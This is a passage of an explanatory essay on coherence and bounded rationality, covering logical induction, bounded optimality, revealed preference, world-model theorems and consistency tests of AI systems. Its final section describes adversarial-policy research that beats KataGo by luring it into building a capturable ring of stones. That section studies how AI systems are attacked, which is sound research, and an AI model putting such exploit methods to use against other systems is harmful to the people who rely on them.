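Logical induction sets a weaker standard than de Finetti's in two ways. Under de Finetti's standard, an agent is incoherent if any Dutch book can be made against it, however hard the bets are to find and however small the guaranteed loss. A logical inductor has to resist only traders that compute their bets in polynomial time, and it can lose a limited amount to each of them.

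### How the algorithm sets its prices

The reasoner has to choose prices at which the traders have no trade worth making, but the traders' orders depend on those prices. This is difficult when a sentence refers to its own price. Let S be the sentence "today's price for S is below 50 cents". S is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price can't switch without passing through a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

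For a single sentence, it is easy to find a price at which the traders' orders cancel. Suppose one trader orders 10 × (0.9 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling, and another orders 30 × (0.5 − p). At 60 cents the first buys three shares and the second sells three, so their orders cancel. This price is the average of the traders' opinions, 90 cents and 50 cents, weighted by the multipliers 10 and 30 in their orders.

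With many sentences, the orders for one can depend on the prices of all the others. The full algorithm works as follows each day:

1. It lists the first n polynomial-time traders. It can generate such a list by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that reaches its limit.
2. It runs each trader with a budget of $1, then $2, then $3 and so on. It scales down the orders so that no version can lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
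3. It adds up all these orders, after multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). This keeps the total possible loss finite.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. Under the theorem, any continuous function from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Each list of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence. The function adds the number of shares in the traders' combined order for each sentence to that sentence's price, then resets any price above $1 to $1 and any price below zero to zero. If a price doesn't change, the combined order for that sentence is zero, or the traders are buying at $1 or selling at zero. They can't gain in any of these cases. Prices close enough to the unmoved point keep the traders' gain below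 2^(−n) dollars.

Suppose some trader could exploit these prices. Its losses would have a limit, so one of its budgets would be large enough never to restrict it. The version of the trader with that budget would gain without limit, and so would the combined order, because all the other versions together can lose at most $2 after scaling. But the combined order gains at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, which is less than $1 in total. So no trader can exploit these prices.

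### What the prices learn

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by repeatedly buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high price. The final prices are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 98 cents, for example, a trader could gain 2 cents a share by buying more every day after the proof appeared.

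Other methods can also achieve this in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski (2012) as an example. They consider it more important that a logical inductor's prices become reasonable before proofs are available.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and running it on n takes 2^n days. On day n, a logical inductor sets a price for the claim that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on n. This price approaches $1 as n grows, even though the deductive process won't confirm the claim until much later. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share and wait for the proof before buying the next. The trader would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than $1.

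The same result holds for any list of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough others.

A logical inductor also gives a sensible answer to Savage's question about π. Suppose that on each day n we ask whether a certain digit is a 7, choosing a digit too far out for the reasoner to calculate in time. If no quick rule picks out a group of these digits in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten, the reasoner's price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents. A reasoner that kept its price at 91 cents would lose money to a trader that sold it tickets.

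However, even the right probabilities can be far from the observed frequencies. Suppose a reasoner has to judge sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. All the sentences in a group are true if one very distant digit of π is even, and false if that digit is odd. If nobody can calculate the digits yet, 50% is the right probability for each sentence. But after 1,111 sentences, at least 90% are true or at least 90% are false, because the last group contains 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues can therefore guarantee a good match between probabilities and frequencies only under further conditions, for example if the reasoner learns how its earlier predictions turned out before it makes the next one.

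### What logical induction doesn't provide

The criterion applies only to the whole endless series of prices. If someone replaced the first million days of a logical inductor's prices with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. So a reasoner could price one ticket on a 7, or a billion of them, at 91 cents and still meet the criterion, as long as it didn't keep doing so forever.

We can't repair this by calculating how long the reasoner needs. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were a theorem. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so if we tried thresholds closer and closer to $1, we would eventually find its price at or below one of them after the named day. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by waiting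 for either a proof or a price that is too low, but no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds its prices by trying one list after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". They suggest that using faster traders, such as ones that run in linear time, would make the reasoner faster but less capable, and leave open whether a practical version would work well. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task.

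Even with endless time, a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true generalisations. In the slow-program example, it becomes almost sure of the output for each number separately. But its price for "the output is 0, 1 or 2 for every number" settles below $1, because arithmetic can't prove the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can learn every true generalisation of this kind and also be coherent in the limit.

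Savage also wanted a theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. Logical induction doesn't assess whether a calculation is worth doing. Users can't direct the algorithm toward one conjecture, and it has no goals that would make one sentence more important than another. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation by Garrabrant and colleagues, also describes a method for assigning probabilities, which an agent would have to combine with a way of choosing actions.

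### From prices to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to decisions. Its agent makes an endless series of choices. A hypothesis is, roughly, a program that recommends an option for each choice and predicts the reward for taking it. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that predict high rewards and whose recommendations earn at least that much.

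Suppose an agent chooses each day between 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts an average payoff of 50 cents. When the agent tests it, the tickets pay about 10 cents on average, so the agent goes back to taking the cash. Now suppose that every hundredth ticket concerns a digit near the beginning of π. Another hypothesis calculates those digits, recommends the ticket whenever the digit is a 7, and predicts a payoff of $1. Its predictions are always correct, so the agent learns to follow its recommendations.

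The agent never has to assign a probability to every statement about π. It must keep testing the first hypothesis, but it can do so less and less often. If it runs these tests only on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on, the average computation they require per day falls towards zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues also want to avoid the contradictions that logical omniscience creates when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent. Suppose a machine predicts which of two boxes an agent will take and puts $1 in the other. An omniscient agent that knew it would take the left box would also know that the dollar was in the right box, which would give it a reason to take the right box instead. An agent that tests hypotheses finds that it never receives the $1 a hypothesis predicts, and learns to expect nothing from either box.

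Players in a game predict one another in much the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games between their agents, which is a result showing that many different patterns of play can be stable. Knowing that two agents meet this standard is therefore often not enough to predict what they will do.

The standard is also less suitable for environments where some mistakes are permanent. An agent that tests every hypothesis will eventually reach one whose test requires stepping off a cliff. A sensible agent in such an environment has to reject some hypotheses without trying them.

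### Choosing the best program for the machine

According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, the statistician I. J. Good (1971) distinguished perfect rationality from what he called type II rationality, which takes into account the time and resources that deliberation uses. A person with type II rationality wouldn't spend $2 to calculate a digit if the right answer would win only $1. But working out whether a calculation is worth doing also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work that out.

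Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging the whole program. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better, on average, on the same machine and range of problems. It doesn't need a justification for each choice, or even a representation of how much computation its reasoning takes.

Suppose a machine has to say whether randomly chosen five-digit numbers are prime, and has time for only eleven divisions per number. To be certain that a number is prime, it would have to try all 65 primes up to 316. We can compare three programs:

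| Program | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Tries the eleven primes up to 31 and answers only if one of them divides the number | About 85% |
| Always answers "not prime" | About 91% |
| Tries the same eleven primes and answers "prime" if none of them divides the number | About 94% |

The first program never outputs a false statement, but it does worst because it often runs out of time. The third does best, although it is incoherent. It labels 10,027 as prime, but if asked whether 10,027 is 37 × 271, it would do one multiplication and output "yes". Avoiding all such conflicts would take more divisions than it has time for.

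Under this standard, incoherence matters only if it lowers a program's score. If bookmakers often offered the machine bets on products like 37 × 271, the third program might lose enough money that another program would score higher. Without such bets, its incoherence doesn't lower its score beyond the wrong answers already counted.

Unlike logical induction, bounded optimality can be used to judge machines with real deadlines. But we have to know which problems the machine will face and how often, and finding the best program can be much harder than solving any of those problems. Russell and Subramanian also suspect, without proof, that simple designs that would choose perfectly given unlimited time may be poor starting points for designing bounded-optimal agents. If they are right, the logical induction algorithm may be a poor guide to building a practical reasoner, even though it meets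 its own standard.

### Measuring incoherence

Another approach is to measure how far an agent's beliefs are from being coherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane do this by comparing the amount a bookmaker can win for certain with the size of the bets. Otherwise, a bookmaker could make any incoherent agent look worse by raising the stakes.

The agent in the earlier coin example, which assigns 60% to heads and 70% to tails, pays $1.30 for two tickets and is certain to lose 30 cents. That loss is 23% of the $1.30 it pays, or 15% of the tickets' combined face value of $2. The choice of what to divide by is partly a matter of convention, so neither percentage is the agent's true degree of incoherence.

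The choice of measure matters for beliefs about mathematics. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a theorem is true, and one agent prices it at 99 cents and another at 1 cent. A bookmaker who buys the ticket from each is certain to win 1 cent from the first and 99 cents from the second. Both agents lose everything they put at risk, so both score 100% on the first measure. On the second measure they score 1% and 99%, which better matches how wrong they are. But any doubt about a theorem still counts as incoherence on the second measure, so that measure doesn't solve Hacking's problem unless we count only the possibilities that the reasoner has not yet ruled out.

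The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel also consider the distance between an agent's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. For the coin, subtracting 15 percentage points from each probability gives the nearest coherent ones, 45% for heads and 55% for tails. De Bona and Staffel argue that an agent can benefit from moving part of the way toward coherence. We can check this for the coin by adding the squared errors of the two probabilities.

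| Heads, tails | Sure loss on the two tickets | Squared error if heads | Squared error if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% | 30 cents | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 52.5%, 62.5% | 15 cents | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 45%, 55% | None | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 5%, 95% | None | 1.81 | 0.01 |

Moving straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities reduces both the sure loss and the error, whichever way the coin lands. But not every way of reducing incoherence helps. An agent that jumped to the probabilities in the last row, which are also coherent, would be much less accurate than before if the coin landed heads.

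The same holds in arithmetic, as in the earlier example of 8,633. The agent could remove the conflict by raising its probability for "not prime" from 75% to 100%, which would be correct. But it could also lower its probability for "not prime and equal to 89 × 97" from 100% to 75%, giving up something it had verified.

Repairing a few beliefs at a time can create new conflicts. Suppose exactly one of three horses must win, and an agent prices a ticket that pays $1 if a given horse wins at 20, 40 and 40 cents respectively. It also prices a $1 ticket on either of the first two horses winning at 80 cents, although the first two prices add up to only 60. If the agent fixes this mismatch by raising the first horse's price to 40 cents, the tickets on the three horses now cost $1.20 in total, and a bookmaker can sell the agent all three for a sure profit of 20 cents.

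To avoid such mistakes, the agent would have to consider all its beliefs together and find the nearest coherent set. With hundreds of linked claims, even checking whether its beliefs are already coherent means solving the NP-complete problem that Georgakopoulos and colleagues studied.

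## Can an agent with an untidy internal design look coherent from outside?

A machine that can't make hundreds of linked beliefs coherent might still remove the conflicts that people can find. Yudkowsky bases a forecast on this in the Arbital page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He accepts that full coherence takes too much computation for any bounded agent, so he forecasts only how advanced agents will look to us.

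### The appearance argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Incoherence leads to behaviour that wastes something the agent wants, as when a traveller pays for three $50 taxi rides and ends up back at the start.
2. Strong, general optimisation removes wasteful behaviour when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. If a human can predict a large mistake in advance, avoiding it must be cheap, so a sufficiently optimised agent will already have stopped making it.
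4. If we can't predict any particular mistake, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent.

Optimisation here could mean that the agent notices it has spent $150 on nothing and changes itself, that its programmers object to the expense, or that a training process favours versions that waste less. None of this requires anyone to know decision theory, because the loss is a problem whether or not anyone calls the behaviour irrational.

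The fourth step is the least secure. Arbital describes it as implicit and says there is no known relevant case where it fails. But we can expect an agent to make mistakes without being able to say which ones. For example, we may know from a chess player's past games that about one in fifty of their moves will be a blunder, and still have no idea which ones.

The earlier example of 8,633, like Arbital's own example of a theorem and its lemma, shows why the claim needs careful wording. The agent gave "not prime" a lower probability than "not prime and equal to 89 × 97". Anyone who keeps a record of its answers can see that they conflict, though this is not a full-blown contradiction because the agent never held both probabilities at the same moment. Arbital offers two ways to rescue the claim.

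There may be a weaker standard of coherence, with its own theory of uncertainty about logic, that advanced agents will appear to obey strictly. Arbital describes this as plausible but doesn't identify the standard. Logical induction is a candidate, but it wouldn't help an observer much, because no finite record could show that an agent had violated it.

The other version is that humans won't be able to predict any specific, large violation of coherence in advance. Arbital recommends relying on this version in practice.

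### Predicting a mistake and recognising one

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah summarises the argument slightly differently, saying that humans shouldn't expect to notice any failures of coherence in a superintelligent agent, because the agent could notice them too. This is a stronger claim than Arbital's, because noticing a failure takes less knowledge than predicting one. We can recognise the conflict about 8,633 from the agent's two answers and one multiplication, but to predict it we would have to know beforehand which facts the agent will work out and which it will miss.

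Sometimes this is easy. Anyone who knows that the earlier prime-testing program tries only eleven divisors can predict that it will label 10,027 as prime and will then confirm that 37 × 271 = 10,027. The third step of the argument therefore requires an agent that can think about each answer for at least as long as the person looking for mistakes.

Even a much faster agent can make mistakes that a person can predict, if the person knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the person multiplies two secret 300-digit primes that both end in 7. The product ends in 9, so the smaller prime could end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and an agent that can't factor the product will give each possibility about 25%. The person then names the two primes and asks how likely it is that they are the factors and the smaller one ends in 7. The agent multiplies them and says 100%. The person could predict this jump with almost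 no work, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to prevent it.

The agent can protect itself by refusing to bet on the number with the person who made it. The conflict between its answers is still visible and predictable, but it costs the agent no money. This is a better reply than objecting that naming the primes gave the agent outside help, because the question about the lemma gives the same kind of help.

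Arbital allows for this kind of exception, noting that there may be predictable incoherences that do an agent no damage and aren't worth even a little computing power to remove. It also lists several other ways the argument could fail:

- Some kind of optimisation might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent but certain to overlook a particular form of incoherence. The agent would also have to tolerate that incoherence in itself.
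- Among the many possible designs for a mind, some probably escape the argument altogether.
- There may be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humans haven't discovered.
- People might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware, while preventing it from improving itself or building other agents. It might then be capable without being well optimised.

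Arbital concludes that a plan for building safe machines should not depend on their becoming coherent unless it has other safeguards.

### Does an untidy agent tidy itself up?

An agent can also look coherent by accident. By Shah's construction, any behaviour, even random twitching, fits some utility function over complete histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that this doesn't protect the agent from pressure to change, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour.

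In her example, a software assistant agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 for evenings only, when the $5 membership had no such restriction. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to things, or likes this exact sequence of deals. But if it really wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison, then it has a reason of its own to change.

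Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually. If she is right, an observer can describe an agent's behaviour correctly today and still be wrong about how stable that behaviour is.

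She describes three ways losses could make agents more coherent. Agents could reform themselves, the people or processes that produce agents could favour coherent ones, or coherent agents could outcompete others. She guesses that an agent that sometimes accepts ten blue balls for a red one, and at other times insists on fifteen, is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of colours. It would then waste less and pursue balls more effectively. She therefore expects the pressure to produce agents with recognisable goals, even though coherence doesn't logically require them.

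This answers people who, as often happens, infer from Shah's argument that we can learn nothing from coherence about how machines will behave. A theorem that rules out no behaviour can still be connected with a process that makes some behaviour more likely. But Grace doesn't know how strong the process is. Humans still show the Allais pattern after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although she adds that computers have sometimes improved far faster.

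The summary page that she wrote for AI Impacts gives conditions, roughly as follows, for the pressure to change an agent without outside intervention:

- The agent can detect the incoherence, which may be a relationship among all its preferences at once.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every exchange.
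- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The first condition conflicts with what we know about computation, because even checking whether linked probabilities are coherent is NP-complete. The third condition is missing from Yudkowsky's pizza example, where the diner preferred the result of every trade. An agent that values red balls more only on Tuesdays isn't incoherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner may still object if the agent pays $15 on a Tuesday for a ball the owner had refused to buy for $13.

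### What a record of purchases can reveal

Grace's argument depends on preferences that an observer may not be able to see. Economists have a precise test that uses only behaviour, based on a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The test takes a record of prices and purchases and checks whether a single utility function could explain all the purchases.

Suppose a shopper buys fruit on two days.

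| | Monday: apples $1, oranges $2 | Tuesday: apples $2, oranges $1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shopper buys | 1 apple and 4 oranges, for $9 | 4 apples and 1 orange, for $9 | $18 |
| The same purchases, swapped | 4 apples and 1 orange, for $6 | 1 apple and 4 oranges, for $6 | $12 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining $3 on more fruit. So if they like fruit, they must strictly prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase shows they strictly prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's. No utility function can fit both preferences.

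A record fails the general test if it contains a loop. A loop is a set of baskets that can be arranged in a circle so that, each time the shopper bought one, the shopper could have afforded the next instead, and at least once the next would have cost less than the one bought. By Afriat's theorem, any record without a loop fits some utility function. Economists call the absence of loops the generalised axiom of revealed preference. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) surveys the subject and includes a proof of the theorem.

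For a shopper who makes the swapped purchases, we can set each basket's utility to the lower of its cost at Monday's prices and its cost at Tuesday's. Both baskets then have a utility of 6. With $6 to spend on Monday, any basket the shopper can afford has a utility of at most 6, because it costs at most $6 at Monday's prices. The same is true on Tuesday. For longer records, Afriat's method multiplies a basket's cost at each day's prices by a suitable weight, adds a suitable starting value for that day, and takes the lowest result.

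This function always rises when the shopper gets more fruit, and never favours extremes over a mixture. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) points out that the test assumes only that every basket has a slightly better one close to it. So if any utility function that meets this assumption fits a record, one with the two tidier properties fits too. An observer therefore can't tell a shopper with odd tastes from one with textbook tastes using a finite record of this kind.

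Afriat's theorem also links incoherence to loss, because a shopper whose record contains a loop could have obtained the same baskets for less money by passing the purchases round the loop, as the table shows. But a shopper can miss a saving of this kind without having a loop in their record. Someone who buys one apple at $1 on one day and two at $2 each on the next spends $5, when swapping the purchases would have brought the total to $4. Their record contains no loop, and they may have bought more on the second day because they had more money.

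A shopper who chooses fruit at random can still pass the test. If prices never change and the shopper spends more each day, every basket was too expensive on all earlier days, so no loop is possible. The test also assumes that tastes are the same on both days and concern only the fruit. Someone who enjoys oranges more on Mondays could make both purchases in the table without wasting anything.

### Can an observer tell that the shopper has limited time?

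Finding the best basket can be very hard when a shopper has to buy whole items and each item's value depends on what else is in the basket. Even if each item has a fixed value, choosing the most valuable set that fits a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. We might therefore expect a real shopper's purchases to differ from an ideal shopper's.

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, prove that if a shopper's record of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that the shopper could maximise in strongly polynomial time, where the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how large the prices are. They conclude that computational limits have "no empirical consequences whatsoever" for the theory of the consumer.

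A crude example, simpler than their result, shows the idea. Suppose we have seen a shopper make 1,000 purchases without any loops. Ignoring ties, we can rank the baskets so that each one comes above every other observed basket the shopper could have afforded when buying it. Someone who carried this list and always bought the highest-ranked basket they could afford would have made the same purchases, and would have had to check the prices of at most 1,000 baskets each time. Their utility function ignores any extra items, but it fits the whole record.

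The 2011 conference version, *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, notes that most hardness results are about agents with an explicit utility function to optimise. Consumer theory requires only that behaviour fit some utility function, which can be much easier.

This supports Yudkowsky's forecast in one respect, because an agent can produce a finite record that looks coherent without vast computation. But the theorem doesn't imply that real agents will produce one. A hurried shopper might still buy the baskets in the first row of the table. The person with the list may also behave quite differently from the original shopper at the next set of prices, so a function that fits past choices perfectly may be useless for prediction.

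### When looking incoherent pays

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, reaches a very different conclusion about choices that involve risk. He considers agents that make many decisions at once, such as how much of each product in a shop to buy. Their choices must be consistent with maximizing the expected value of some continuous utility function, and they must choose in polynomial time from every menu he allows, however many decisions it involves.

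Suppose you can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each of two kinds of fruit, you choose between a ticket that gives you one piece if a coin lands heads and a ticket that gives you one piece if it lands tails. The same coin toss decides both kinds. If you choose heads for one kind and tails for the other, you are certain to eat. But if you consider each kind alone, the two tickets seem equally good, so you may choose heads for both and go hungry half the time.

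With 300 kinds of fruit, choosing the best combination can be as hard as the maximum satisfiability problem. In one version of the choice, a random draw picks a condition, such as "coin 1 is heads or coin 7 is tails", from a list. For each coin, you choose a heads ticket or a tails ticket, which wins you a piece of fruit if that result would satisfy the condition drawn. You get fruit exactly when your 300 choices satisfy the condition drawn. Your chance is best when your choices satisfy as many conditions on the list as possible, and nobody knows a fast way to find such choices.

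Camara proves that the difficulty is general. If an agent treats all its decisions as interchangeable and P is not equal to NP, it can maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if its utility is a sum with a separate term for each decision:

u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Such an agent loses nothing by making each decision separately. To be such an agent, an investor who cares only about total income would have to be indifferent to risk, because a function of the total can be split up in this way only if it is a straight line.

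If the decisions aren't interchangeable, the agent can take some connections between them into account. For example, it might decide which sunscreen and which coat it would buy in each city, then choose a city. But Camara shows, using a stronger assumption about hard problems, that such connections must be fairly sparse.

This is compatible with the theorem of Echenique and colleagues, which covers finite records. Camara points out that a program can memorise the best choice for any finite list of menus. His results restrict an agent's choices across all possible menus, so no finite set of observations would show that an agent had broken the restriction.

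An agent with limited time may be better off if its choices don't fit expected utility at all. Suppose a person values the square root of their total winnings and faces 98 decisions, each between ticket A and ticket B. One draw will pick a number from 1 to 100. Ticket A pays $1 on number 1 in the first decision, on number 2 in the second, and so on up to 98. Ticket B pays $1 on 99 or 100 in every decision.

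| How the person chooses | Result | Average square root of winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Considers each decision alone, so always takes B | 2% chance of $98 | About 0.20 |
| Always takes A | 98% chance of $1 | 0.98 |
| Goes through the decisions in order, counting only the tickets already chosen | 99% chance of $1 | 0.99 |

The method in the last row is a greedy algorithm. It takes B in the first decision because B is twice as likely to pay. After that, another B would only add a second dollar to numbers that already pay a dollar, so it takes A in the other 97 decisions.

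Camara proves that, for many goals of this kind, the greedy algorithm always achieves at least half of the best possible average. Assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, a fast agent that fits expected utility can't guarantee any fixed share of that best average, because it has to treat a large group of its decisions separately. With 9,998 decisions of the same kind, always taking B would achieve only about 2% of what always taking A would.

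The greedy algorithm breaks only the continuity axiom in a limited sense, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Camara also shows how to improve on any fast method that fits expected utility by running it alongside the greedy algorithm and using whichever answer is better. The combination is still fast, never does worse on any menu and does better on some. So for these goals, every fast method that fits expected utility is dominated by another fast method.

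The pressure Grace describes could therefore push a bounded agent away from coherence. If designers reward an agent for its results and limit its time, they may produce one whose choices fit no utility function and whose results would get worse if this incoherence were removed. Yudkowsky's second step gives no reason to expect that the incoherence will be removed, because that step applies only when a better alternative is easy to compute.

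An agent that almost always makes the best choice could easily look like an ideal maximiser to someone who saw only a few of its choices. Camara's *Tractable Choice* discusses an algorithm that finds the best option within a minute in 99% of cases and takes a year in the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse in the remaining 1%. Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, but it doesn't count as rational on the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time.

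### What must a capable agent contain?

An agent may need accurate information about the world to choose well. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that, under certain conditions, we can recover this information from the agent's behaviour.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that still choose well after someone changes how their environment works. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and scores 1 if it has one in the rain or leaves it at home when it's dry, and 0 otherwise. Someone then makes it rain with probability q and otherwise lets the weather take its course. If the agent starts to carry the umbrella once q reaches 37.5%, the natural chance of rain must be 20%, because the overall chance of rain is then 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The switching point lets us calculate a probability, much as von Neumann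 and Morgenstern used a point of indifference to measure the utility of an apple.

We can also find out what causes what by making other changes, such as forcing the sky to be cloudy. Richens and Everitt prove that the best choices under all changes of this type determine a complete causal model of everything that influences the agent's score. If the choices fall slightly short of the best, the model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, they prove that an agent with a good enough causal model has the information it needs to choose well after such changes.

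The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except finely balanced cases such as when a cause changes how much an outcome varies but not its average. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title indicates that the theorem also holds when decisions do affect the environment.

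Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act on their surroundings, like the captain of the boat. Someone gives the agent a goal that may have up to n stages, such as visiting several harbours in order. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They then prove that the agent's policy determines the probability P of every transition, such as reaching East when the boat sets out for it from North, with an error of at most:

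√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose the captain's first action commits him to one of two goals, either that more than k of the next 100 crossings reach East or that k or fewer do. If each crossing has a 70% chance of success, a good captain will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "k or fewer" when it is well above. We can find the probability by varying k until his choice changes.

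For a transition with a probability of 50%, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 stages must have a model accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points. With 1,001 stages, the permitted error falls to about 2.4 points. But if something happens one time in a thousand, the permitted error at 101 stages is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

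This theorem requires that the environment have finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it can see the current state. The last condition excludes the captain in fog. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices can't be used to put useful bounds on the environment's transition probabilities.

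They deliberately don't assume the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage, which they say current agents don't satisfy. Their theorem doesn't establish those axioms either, because the goals come from outside and the agent needs no preferences of its own. For example, a captain who can reach any harbour on request, and has accurate odds for every crossing, could still have circular preferences about pizza.

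The agent also doesn't need a separate store of probabilities that it consults before each choice. The proof treats the policy as a rule that gives an action for every history and goal. An enormous look-up table or a messy collection of special cases would satisfy the proof's conditions if the resulting actions were good enough. The policy must contain the information, but it can be in any form. To extract it by this method, an observer must know which goal the agent is pursuing each time.

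## Do capable AI systems look coherent when people test them?

Yudkowsky forecasts that people won't be able to predict any specific, large violation of coherence in a sufficiently optimised agent. Chess and Go programs are the fairest test of this so far because they have long played far better than any human, though each can do only one thing. Language models can do much more, but the ones in the experiments below date from 2023 to 2025 and were nowhere near as far above human ability.

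### A chess engine and a rotated board

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors in Leela Chess Zero. This chess engine plays too well for any person to check its evaluations, so the researchers had it evaluate pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and in the main tests it examined 400 positions before giving each one.

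| Change to the board | Boards tested | Evaluation moved by more than 0.1 | Evaluation moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect it (no pawns) | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some affected play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put the chance at 0%. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also failed some checks of every type.

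Shah's summary of the appearance argument, that humans shouldn't expect to notice any failures of coherence, doesn't hold for these engines, because a beginner can see that a rotated board is the same board. Arbital's version holds up better. Rotation moved the evaluation by more than 0.5 on roughly 180 boards, and nobody could have named those boards in advance. Fluri and colleagues had to run the engine on every board to find them. They also tried a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered boards to make the contradictions worse. It found up to nine times as many of the largest failures as random search, but it also had to run Leela at every step.

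An engine could remove the rotation failures with little computation by turning every pawnless board to a standard orientation before evaluating it. Its evaluations of a board and its rotations would then always agree. But the evaluations might be just as wrong as before, and pawnless boards are rare in master games, so the change would win few extra games. The rotation failures therefore fit Arbital's exception for incoherence that isn't worth even a little computing power to remove.

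### A trick that beats Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a much more damaging mistake in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. They trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

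The attacker is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other superhuman programs that are vulnerable to the same trick.

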